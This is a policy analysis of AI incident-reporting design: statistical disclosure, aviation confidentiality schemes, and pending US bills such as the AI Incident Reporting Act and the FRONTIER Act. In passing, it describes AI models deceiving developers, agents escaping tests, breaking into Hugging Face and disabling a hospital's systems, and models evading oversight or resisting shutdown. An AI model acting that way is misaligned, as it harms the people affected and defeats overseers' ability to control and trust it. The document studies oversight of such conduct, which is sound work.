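| Type of incident | Company A | Company B | Company C | Company D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
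| Model deceives its developer | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Loss of control causes injury | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stolen weights lead to injury | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All incidents | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Statistical agencies often suppress a figure if fewer than three companies contributed to it. If California followed that rule, it could publish only the overall total of six in the bottom corner, because two companies contributed to the deception total and one to each of the others. A reader would learn that six incidents had happened but not whether they involved theft, injury or deception.

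If the state published the whole final column instead, many readers could work out who was responsible. A theft of model weights that injured someone would probably have been in the news, so readers would recognise Company B. Company A, which knows it filed three of the four deception reports, would learn that one of its rivals had filed the fourth. If there were only two developers, each could find the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total.

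Naming the companies would solve this problem, but the counts still would not measure safety. Suppose Company A's agents carried out 400 million tasks that year and Company B's carried out 50 million. Company A had four times as many incidents but half the rate, with one per 100 million tasks compared with one per 50 million. NHTSA gives the same warning about its crash data, because companies do not have to tell it how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that a count with no measure of exposure mixes up how a system behaves with how widely people use it. The senators who wrote to NHTSA want it to collect mileage and fleet sizes for this reason.

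Even rates would be unreliable with so few incidents. If a developer's risk stayed constant at an average of two independent incidents a year, chance would produce a year with none about one time in seven, and a year with four or more about as often. A newspaper might report the first as a success and the second as a crisis, although the risk had not changed. Combining several years would help in an industry that changes slowly, but a five-year total for AI would cover models that have little in common.

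A short account of each incident avoids most of these difficulties because it is useful however few other incidents there are. The two Tesla crashes under remote control were worth knowing about even though there were only two. Such accounts would often reveal the developer, even if the authority withheld its name. An authority that publishes them should therefore assume that readers will identify the developer, and should give the developer a short, fixed period before publication to correct errors and add a comment.

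## Should a report be usable against the company that files it?

A report can harm the company that filed it even if the public never sees it. The authority might use it to justify a fine, or a court might order its release to someone suing the company. Many aviation schemes restrict such uses, and a bill before the US Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), would do the same for AI developers.

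The evidence suggests that protecting people who file reports brings in more reports, but nearly all of it concerns individual pilots and air traffic controllers. It is less clear that a large company, with lawyers and a legal duty to report, needs the same protection.

### The case for protection

Supporters of protecting reports point out that the person who knows most about a mistake is often the person who made it. If they could lose their licence for reporting it, they will probably keep quiet, and the authority will neither punish the mistake nor learn from it. Moxon reported that Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic control, argued that prosecutions create a "don't get caught" culture with few reports and little improvement. It cited a 1998 incident in Amsterdam, in which the pilots of a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned take-off in poor visibility after spotting another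 jet. Three controllers faced prosecution over the incident in 2000, according to FlightGlobal.

A crash in the United States had already shown the danger of airlines not sharing reports of near misses. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

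The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 by starting its own reporting programme, which received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that it could not be the one to receive reports because it also punishes pilots. NASA then took over receiving them.

Few supporters of protecting reports want complete protection. GAIN Working Group E, an international group of airlines, unions and regulators, considers a "no-blame" culture neither feasible nor desirable because a small proportion of unsafe acts are deliberate. It argues for a clear line between honest mistakes and conduct that deserves punishment.

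### The case against

Critics can argue that a company in a mandatory scheme shouldn't need a reward for obeying the law, since it already has a duty to report and can face a fine for staying silent. This argument is strong when the authority would find out about the incident anyway. It is weaker for details that only the company knows, because the company can file the required report without being candid.

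Protection may also make people less careful. GAIN Working Group E quotes the argument, from a commentary on American criminal law, that the threat of punishment gives people an additional motive to take care. It also quotes two legal scholars who reply that someone unaware of a risk arguably cannot be deterred. The reply applies better to a tired air traffic controller than to a company, which can decide how much to spend looking for risks.

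The most serious objection to keeping reports out of court is that someone injured by an AI system may have no other plain account of what went wrong. Without the report, the victim will have to work it out from technical logs, which takes time and expensive experts. Supporters of protection would answer that an unprotected report might have contained very little, so the victim loses less than it seems. That depends on how much protection changes what companies report.

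### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected voluntary reports since April 1976. Anyone can report a hazard or a mistake, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. NASA runs the system. The FAA helps fund it but does not see who filed a report, apart from the exceptions below.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, with the reporter's name included in both cases. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and warns whoever can fix the problem.

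The reporter's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify something. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved, and NASA eventually destroys the original report. The FAA knows of no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. But once the strip is returned, nobody can ask the reporter new questions, which would be a serious problem for an AI incident whose cause took weeks to find.

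Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency will not use a report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

The second is limited relief from penalties, which matters when the FAA learns of a violation from another source. Suppose radar shows that a pilot flew through an assigned altitude. The FAA can open a case using the radar data. If the pilot produces the stamped strip, the FAA may still find that a violation occurred, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence as long as:

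- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It received 106,087 in 2023, and by April 2026 it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month and had collected over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, of which 4,695 came from airline and air taxi pilots and only 260 from mechanics. NASA issued 36 alerts that month. Such alerts can lead to small repairs. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and repaint an "X" on pavement that pilots could mistake for a taxiway, although the existing markings met the required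 standard.

These numbers do not measure the effect of protection very well. NASA made reporting easier over the years by accepting reports online. The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many aircraft, although protection had not been reduced. Some pilots probably file mainly to get the stamped strip, which is a kind of insurance. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, the agency does not verify or validate the reports. The system is good at revealing hazards but cannot measure how common they are.

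### Denmark's law of 2001

Denmark provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 1997 its aviation authority had to reveal the contents of incident reports under freedom of information law. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official at the authority. Air traffic controllers who were partly to blame for an incident also feared punishment, and some did not report aircraft that had come too close together.

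In 2001, the Danish Parliament required pilots, air traffic controllers, certified mechanics and certified airports to report a wide range of events or risk a fine. In return, the law made the reports confidential and exempted them from freedom of information requests. Anyone who revealed a report unlawfully could be punished. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* explains that those who reported within 72 hours were also immune from penalties, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. An employer could still retrain a controller or remove them from duty for safety reasons.

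Reports increased sharply, but by how much depends on what is counted.

| Reports | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All reports from air traffic control | 15 in a year | 980 in the first year |
| Air traffic control reports of aircraft too close together | 15 in a year | 40 to 50 in the first year |
| Pilots' reports of operational events | Not given | Up by more than 75% |

The first two rows come from GAIN Working Group E and the third from Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

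The rise from 15 to 980 reports is the least informative figure. All 15 of the earlier reports seem to have concerned aircraft that came too close together. The new rules also covered events such as radio failures and departures from procedure, so many of the 980 reports were of kinds that controllers had not previously filed. Reports of comparable events roughly tripled. The increase also lasted, with the authority receiving about 3,700 reports a year from all groups until early 2007.

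These counts are good evidence that controllers had been leaving out serious events, since it is unlikely that three times as many aircraft suddenly came too close together. But they cannot show that protection caused the increase. The law that protected controllers who reported also made reporting compulsory. The air traffic control company also briefed its staff extensively, introduced electronic reporting, and set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists to follow up reports and tell controllers what they had found. Any of these changes could have increased reporting on its own.

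The fall in reporting after 1997 is better evidence in one respect, because it followed a loss of secrecy rather than a package of reforms. But it mainly suggests that people dislike having their reports released to the press. It doesn't show how they would respond if a report stayed secret but a court could use it.

A count of reports also doesn't measure safety. Danish reports of private aircraft entering runways without permission rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to nine in 2006. The authority had run a safety campaign in late 2002 and took the later fall as a sign that safety had improved. That may well be right, but the count would also have fallen if people had reported a smaller share of the incidents.

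The stack pulls that offshore drilling companies failed to report to SafeOCS suggest that protection is also not always enough to get incidents reported. NASA notes that American health care has developed reporting systems modelled on ASRS, but that doesn't show that the design works as well in hospitals. A pilot could die because of an unreported hazard, so removing the fear of punishment may be enough to get pilots to report. Doctors and AI developers face less personal danger, so protection alone might achieve less.

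### Four different protections

A company that files a report could receive four separate kinds of protection, which debates often treat as one. The table shows what each prevents and how much of it H.R. 9477 would give a developer.

| Protection | What it prevents | What can still happen | Under H.R. 9477 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The recipient revealing the report or who filed it | The recipient can act on the report itself | Partial: the Commerce Department can share reports with other federal agencies |
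| Exemption from public records law | A journalist or competitor obtaining the report on request | The authority can use it for enforcement, and a court may be able to order its release | Full, at federal, state and local level |
| Exclusion from evidence | Anyone using the report to prove a case against the filer | Others can prove the same facts with different evidence | Broad, with three exceptions |
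| Immunity for the conduct | Punishment for what happened, however strong the other evidence | The authority can still learn from the event and order repairs | None |

A scheme can offer confidentiality, exclusion from enforcement or immunity without offering the others. California's public records exemption, for example, would not by itself stop the Attorney General from using a report in a lawsuit. ASRS offers confidentiality and exclusion from FAA enforcement, plus narrow immunity through the stamped strip it returns to the reporter.

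People easily confuse exclusion from evidence with immunity, as accounts of the Danish law show. The difference could decide whether an air traffic controller keeps their job. According to the government's 2003 paper, nobody can be prosecuted "on basis of" their own report, which is exclusion from evidence. SKYbrary describes something closer to immunity, since a controller who reports a mistake is protected even if a pilot reports it independently.

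Excluding a report from evidence harms victims less than granting the company immunity, because they can still win with other evidence. It also protects the company less. The company gains little from the exclusion if it expects the other evidence to come out anyway, and it may still prefer not to report if it expects that evidence to stay hidden.

### The use restriction in the AI Incident Reporting Act

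The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced by Representative Moran, would require developers of designated models to report to the Secretary of Commerce. It would also place a two-part restriction on how those reports can be used.

Under the first part, nobody could use a report in any civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it, or obtain it through discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit demands documents from the other. The same would apply to material the developer created for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report. The second part would prevent federal, state and local governments from using the submitted information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it.

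There are three exceptions. Agencies can use the information to respond to or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. The Commerce Department can use it to enforce the reporting duty itself. And the developer remains liable for the underlying incident if someone can establish liability with information obtained independently of the report.

H.R. 9477 is more generous than the aviation rules in that it makes no exception for criminal or deliberate acts. ASRS excludes crimes and accidents, and the Danish immunity excludes gross negligence. The closest American precedent for protecting a company, FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), prevents the FAA from using an airline's flight data against it, except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. Under H.R. 9477, if a developer's report revealed that managers had knowingly put people in danger, prosecutors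 could not use the report against the company.

The ban on using reports "to regulate" a developer is also hard to interpret. If six reports showed the same weakness in how companies test their models, an agency might want to require better testing. That rule would regulate the companies that filed the reports, so they could challenge it. The agency would probably rely on the public safety exception, but the bill doesn't explain how far it extends. Bommasani and colleagues, by contrast, hoped incident reports would help governments modernise their regulatory and enforcement powers.

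### A developer that reports its own failure

Suppose the bill has become law, and on 3 May 2027 a developer discovers that one of its agents escaped from a test and shut down a hospital's computers. The shutdown delayed a patient's operation, leaving her with a permanent injury. A month earlier, a manager had dismissed two alerts about the same test. The developer files an honest report, which describes the alerts, by the seven-day deadline of 10 May.

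| Who wants to use the report | Purpose | Can they? | Other evidence they could seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Warn other hospitals | Yes | The hospital's account |
| Commerce Department | Penalise omissions from the report | Yes | The developer's records, which it can demand |
| The patient | Sue the developer | No | The hospital's logs, and the developer's existing logs and messages |
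| The patient | Sue the hospital | Possibly, because the restriction covers only cases against the developer | The hospital's records |
| A state attorney general | Sue the developer over unsafe testing | No | The developer's existing records, by subpoena |
| A journalist | Publish it | No | The patient, the hospital or the developer's staff |

The developer benefits somewhat from being candid, since nobody can read its description of the dismissed alerts to a jury. But it can still be held responsible, because the patient's lawyers can demand the alerts and the manager's messages, which existed before the report and so were not created solely for it. This seems a fair balance in principle.

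It might not work so well in practice, because the patient needs to know whom to sue. The hospital may not know which model attacked it, just as Hugging Face didn't at first. The developer's report would identify the model, but the bill doesn't require anyone to tell the patient. The bill could easily add a duty to inform the people and organisations harmed, without giving them the report itself.

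The word "independently" could also lead to disputes. If a federal agency read about the alerts in the report and then demanded the original records, the developer could argue that the agency knew to ask for them only because of the report. The FAA's rule on ASRS reports explicitly covers information derived from them, whereas the bill leaves the question to the courts. A state attorney general who had never seen the report would have a much easier case, so receiving reports could make an agency less able to enforce the law. Separating the staff who read reports from those who investigate violations would help. New Zealand's aviation authority does this, and passes information from safety investigations to enforcement staff only in serious cases such as recklessness.

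The bill might also make it harder to prosecute a developer for a dishonest report. If the developer had left out the alerts, the Commerce Department could use the report to show that it was incomplete and seek a civil penalty. But prosecutors charged Cruise under a general criminal law against false records, not under the crash-reporting order. The bill bars the use of reports in criminal cases against the developer, except to enforce its own requirements, so a court might reject a similar charge against an AI developer. Congress could avoid this by removing protection from knowingly false reports. Alaska Airlines had a similar rule for its employees, who could face discipline if they withheld critical details from an error report.

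The "sole purpose" test would affect how companies investigate. If engineers write one analysis both to fix the fault and to prepare the report, the patient's lawyers could probably obtain it. A cautious company might therefore ask its lawyers to run a separate investigation for the report and tell its engineers to write down as little as possible. The Commerce Department would then receive a frank account, but the company's own records would be less useful for preventing the next failure.

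The restriction also gives developers a reason to keep their accounts of incidents private. It covers what a company submits to the Commerce Department but not what it publishes, so a victim could use a blog post describing the same alerts against the company. Lawyers might well advise a developer to put everything in the confidential report and publish almost nothing.

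## What would the bills and recommendations now pending change?

The AI Incident Reporting Act is one of several proposals that would change how AI developers report incidents. The two main House bills would cover many incidents that hurt nobody, which the state laws mostly leave out. The bills differ on whether developers must correct their reports, and neither would let the public read those reports.

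None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who is behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July version | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | In House committees |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Representative Trahan | Summary released on 19 November, with bill text to follow |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Representative Moran | Introduced in the House |
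| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Outline released in November |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Under discussion |
| Anthropic's federal bill | Anthropic | Private draft, leaked in October |
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | California | Recommendations published in November |
| Changes to SB 53 | OpenAI | Request made in August |

Any House bill that this Congress doesn't pass before the next one begins in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the next Congress, Democrats will control both chambers but not the White House.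 The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan openings but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Incidents that hurt nobody

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes its four "critical safety incidents" from the state laws: unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and deception of the developer. Its important change is to drop the requirement of a death or injury for unauthorised access and loss of control, so a developer would have to report stolen weights before anyone had misused them. Under the bill, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, because it had clearly lost control of its agents.

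The bill doesn't define "loss of control". An agent that breaks into another company's servers would surely qualify, but one that edits a file it was told to leave alone might not. The California Attorney General counted at least 80 incidents that OpenAI alone would have had to report.

The FRONTIER Act would initially use the state laws' computing threshold, which a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise but not lower. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, incidents involving those models could fall outside the law.

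The AI Incident Reporting Act has no fixed computing threshold. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers it covers, giving particular weight to what the models can do. Its list of reportable activity is much wider than the FRONTIER Act's, and includes a model attempting to:

- evade human oversight
- deceive the people testing or operating it
- get round safeguards
- resist being shut down
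- gain unauthorised access to systems.

Behaviour can be reportable under the bill even if it harms nobody and doesn't increase catastrophic risk. The bill exempts behaviour that appears solely because an evaluation was designed to elicit it, but only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour doesn't indicate that the model would act similarly once deployed. Like California's narrower exclusion, this exemption probably wouldn't have covered OpenAI's agents.

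Attempted theft of weights is reportable too if the developer thinks it had a credible prospect of success.

A separate item would require developers to report near misses, which are listed incidents or harms that were reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, but were prevented only by something unrelated to the developer's safeguards. For example, if a model gave a student a workable method for making a nerve agent, and harm was avoided only because the student had no intention of using it, the developer would have to report it. California's law would not require a report in that case.

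The word "only" could let developers avoid reporting some incidents. If the company had also suspended the student's account a day later, it might argue that its own controls had helped prevent the harm. It might still have to report the failure as a dangerous capability, because the bill covers those too.

The bill's most unusual feature is that a developer would have to report a model that could give serious help with weapons or large-scale cyberattacks, even if nobody had misused it. The developer would also have to report evidence that a model can substantially speed up AI research, if this could have serious implications for security or safety. The research requirement applies only when the model does this "unprompted", which is an odd limit because engineers normally ask models for help with research.

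Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act may also expand incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the bill would do this and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement. Trahan has not yet published the bill's text, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which incidents it would add. California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, also recommends widening the conditions that trigger a report under the state's law.

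### Would there be too many reports?

The Frontier Model Forum has warned that broad definitions make serious cases harder to spot. The warning applies most clearly to the AI Incident Reporting Act, which covers even minor attempts to get round safeguards. If a developer's agents carried out 100 million tasks a month and tried to get round a safeguard in one task in 100,000, the developer would have to report 1,000 events a month, or more than 30 a day.

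Supporters of a broad trigger could reply that the bill directs the Secretary to minimise unnecessary duplication and "undue reporting burden". The Secretary might let developers group routine cases, much as the FDA accepts summaries of many device malfunctions. These summaries would have to be at least weekly to meet the bill's seven-day deadline, whereas the FDA's are quarterly.

The objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act. Thefts of model weights are presumably rare, and an office with even a few specialists could handle 80 reports of losses of control. The escapes before the Hugging Face attack suggest that those reports would also be worth reading.

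### How quickly would a report arrive?

The FRONTIER Act gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that the incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The AI Incident Reporting Act allows seven days from when the developer knows, or reasonably believes, that reportable activity has occurred. California's November report recommends replacing the state's 15-day deadline with one of 48 hours.

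These differences could have mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI discovered a serious compromise of its own systems six days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The table assumes that OpenAI had enough evidence on 5 July to recognise a reportable incident, and that California's wider triggers would have covered it.

| Proposal | Deadline | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| California's November recommendations | 48 hours | 7 July, the day testing resumed |
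| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | 8 July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Seven days | 12 July, after the attack had begun |

The AI Incident Reporting Act would also direct the Secretary to require faster reports of activity that poses an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. This might not have helped, because OpenAI evidently thought it was safe to resume testing.

All these deadlines depend on what the developer knows. A company that doesn't watch its models closely will have less to report, and will look safer than one that does. In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, which would address part of this problem. The requirement would be more useful if the law also made someone act on the results, since OpenAI let the test continue after its own monitoring tool raised an alert in June.

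The bills also require different information. The FRONTIER Act's short list of required information is much like California's. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation, such as the incident's cause or the model's version. But the bill sets no deadline for such a regulation, so the first reports could contain as little as California allows.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would require much more from the start. A report would have to include, as far as the developer knows them, the date of discovery, any suspected attacker, the weakness involved, any failure of safeguards, and the implications for national security or public safety. An official could use these details to decide what to ask next.

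### Who would check the reports?

Like the state laws, the FRONTIER Act requires a review of developers' reports but sets no standard for that review. Its section on incident reporting doesn't expressly let the Under Secretary demand a developer's logs, although a regulation on what reports must contain might partly achieve the same result.

State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the reports, and those who did could sue developers for breaking the reporting rules. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. Unlike California's penalty, it would apply to smaller frontier developers too. An attorney general who had received a complaint from a victim could compare it with what the developer had reported.

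The bill's main innovation is the independent verification organisation. Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to retain one. The Under Secretary would license these organisations, which would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the verifier would send its assessment to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. This form of parallel filing would prevent the developer from softening the findings before the government saw them.

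A verifier would assess whether the developer's safety practices are adequate, not whether a particular incident report is true. But it would have good reason to look at incidents, because the Under Secretary would have to revoke the verifier's licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. A verifier that ignored a series of escapes from a test environment would therefore risk losing its licence.

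A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model, initially for up to 45 days. That would give the Commerce Department some of the power California used to suspend Cruise's permit, though only in extreme cases.

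The bill is less clear about a separate yearly audit, which would apply to developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. One provision requires the developer to send the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the audit report. Another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions, which would include the audit report. California's November recommendations avoid this confusion by having outside verifiers send their unredacted findings to the state.

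The FRONTIER Act's reporting section prohibits knowingly inaccurate statements in the reports that developers publish about new models, but not in incident reports. Prosecutors could presumably still use the general criminal law, as they did against Cruise. Applying the prohibition to both kinds of report would be simpler.

Employees might reveal a false or missing report, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations (ARI's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*).

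The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Secretary inspect records, subpoena witnesses and order a developer to hand over records it had left out, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. For example, if a developer reported a software flaw but omitted the earlier alerts, the Secretary could demand them. However, the bill doesn't require anyone to review the reports, and it doesn't provide for outside verifiers. Its restriction on using reports against developers could also make officials cautious about acting on the information they obtain.

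Anthropic's draft bill would rely on outside evaluators who register with the Commerce Department. These evaluators would regularly review each developer, and developers would report major safety incidents to the department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, says this period would start when the evaluator completed its assessment. An evaluator that noticed the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could therefore wait almost two months to report it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the period appears to start when the verifier reaches its conclusion about the risk.

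Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reported.

### Could the Commerce Department cope?

Both House bills and Anthropic's draft would send reports to the Commerce Department, so all three depend on the department's ability to understand them. The FRONTIER Act would give the department 180 days to set up a reporting channel. During that time, the department's new Under Secretary would also be writing rules on safety frameworks and licensing the first verifiers. The bill would charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them, while New York's fee helps pay for the office that reads the reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act would provide no dedicated funding.

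The department's willingness to confront large companies may matter as much as its expertise. In November lawmakers criticised it for not acting earlier against Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer that the department's agents had investigated for suspected chip smuggling. The department said it had followed proper procedure, Lau and colleagues note. That case concerned export controls, but an office that received a worrying incident report from a leading AI company would face similar pressures.

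Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can answer that verifiers would do much of the technical work and that state attorneys general could act if the department didn't. That is reasonable for the largest developers, but smaller frontier developers would have no licensed verifier. Most state attorneys general probably also have few people who can interpret an agent's logs.

Congress may also try to investigate incidents itself. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which Moran will co-chair, plans to use its members' contacts in industry and government to assess what caused an incident. The caucus might well respond quickly, but an informal group of legislators can't replace an office with investigators and legal powers.

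### Corrections and publication

The FRONTIER Act would create a channel for developers to amend their reports "as necessary". The phrase could mean that a developer must correct an important error, but the bill doesn't state that duty explicitly or set a deadline. A developer that found an incident's real cause in the sixth week might not report it, as it could choose to do in California. The bill would let the Under Secretary regulate reporting procedures, which might be enough to fix this.

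The AI Incident Reporting Act handles updates considerably better. The Secretary must require supplemental reports as further material information emerges about the event and the developer's efforts to reduce the risk. Because the initial report must include any known or suspected cause, a later discovery about the cause would clearly be relevant. The bill sets no deadline for supplements and requires no final report, so the Secretary would have to add these requirements by regulation. Neither bill provides a procedure for retracting a report or requires the department to keep earlier versions.

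The public would learn little under either bill. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly report to Congress and the president, beginning by 1 January 2028, with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents the Under Secretary has reviewed. The report would have to exclude anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or a developer's methods of preventing risk. Because there are so few frontier developers, it would have the same problem as California's yearly summary.

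The FRONTIER Act's section on incident reports makes filing confidential and limits access to officials who need to know, but it doesn't explicitly exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act. A journalist might therefore try to obtain individual reports under that law. The bill does exempt verifiers' assessment reports, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). The department could still withhold parts of an incident report under existing exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets. It is also unclear whether state public records laws would apply to the copies that attorneys general received. Developers would want Congress to settle these questions before they described an unfixed weakness in detail.

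The AI Incident Reporting Act would give the public less information but Congress more. It would exempt reports from public records laws and require no public summary. The Secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report about an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of receiving any supplemental report.

Under that wording, the Secretary doesn't have to tell Congress about an event that ended before the developer filed its initial report, unless the developer later supplements the report. Congress therefore might not learn about such an event if the developer stops investigating it.

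### Would a federal law replace the state ones?

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office named the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause was aimed at, even though the word "new" might seem to protect them.

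Technology companies have a fair complaint about duplication. From January, a developer may have to report one incident to four state offices. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants "a harmonized national approach". The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate relies on the association's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Incident reports from a few developers seem unlikely to account for much of the estimate.

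Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, who plans to reintroduce a bill that would require incident reports, argues that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. The record so far partly supports this argument, since the FRONTIER Act took most of its reporting rules from state laws and improved the triggers.

Displacing state law also carries a legal risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that the July bill does not tie its ban on state rules to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency requirements, the ban could remain in force without them. The essay suggests that one extra sentence would fix this.

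Trahan's revision instead uses "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one and override weaker ones (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the beginning of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

A federal floor would leave California free to adopt the 48-hour deadline, but someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one. Suppose the revised bill keeps the July triggers and deadline. Illinois's law would have weaker triggers, because it covers loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, but it requires two state offices to review every report. If a court compared the laws as a whole, Illinois might lose the second review. If it compared them clause by clause, the developer would follow the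 federal trigger and still report to Illinois. The bill could avoid years of litigation by specifying which comparison to use.

Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so the draft is consistent with that position only if the bill is strong enough. After safety advocates criticised the leaked draft, Anthropic told The Next Web that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it said was not precise enough.

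A single federal form could remove most of the duplication without displacing any state's law. Developers would complete it once, and the Commerce Department would forward it to the states, which could ask for anything else their own laws require. The FRONTIER Act already provides for sending reports securely to state attorneys general, so it would supply much of the system needed to forward the form.

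## How could these designs be applied to developers of advanced AI?

Older industries have already tried most of the rules an AI reporting scheme would need, but they wrote them for large numbers of companies whose equipment breaks in fairly familiar ways. Frontier developers are few, and they hold most of the evidence about their own incidents. Many of those incidents happen before a model is released, the behaviour may not be reproducible, and some details are dangerous to publish.

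### Which borrowed rules would still work?

The California and New York laws apply to only a handful of developers, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. An authority could therefore read every report closely. European aviation authorities can hardly do this, because they receive about 800 reports a day. Aviation's rule that an official must review the company's own risk rating would work well for AI incident reports.

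Voluntary participation would work less well with so few AI developers, because each absence would matter more. When US railways copied NASA's confidential scheme, only 23 of about 800 companies took part, according to Wei and Heim. If two of six AI developers stayed out, the scheme would miss a third of developers, and those two might be the ones with the most to hide. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers in a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith, but a legal duty seems simpler.

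Unlike a plane crash, which leaves wreckage, an AI incident may leave only logs, which the developer may delete on a schedule. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers the option of having nothing stored. An investigator who started in the sixth week after an incident might find no records left. The car-crash rule that a company must explain every missing item is still useful, but AI developers should also have to preserve the relevant logs from the first alert. *The need for an effective AI incident reporting framework* compares such records to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but a developer can choose what its logs leave out, which an airline cannot do with its flight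 recorder.

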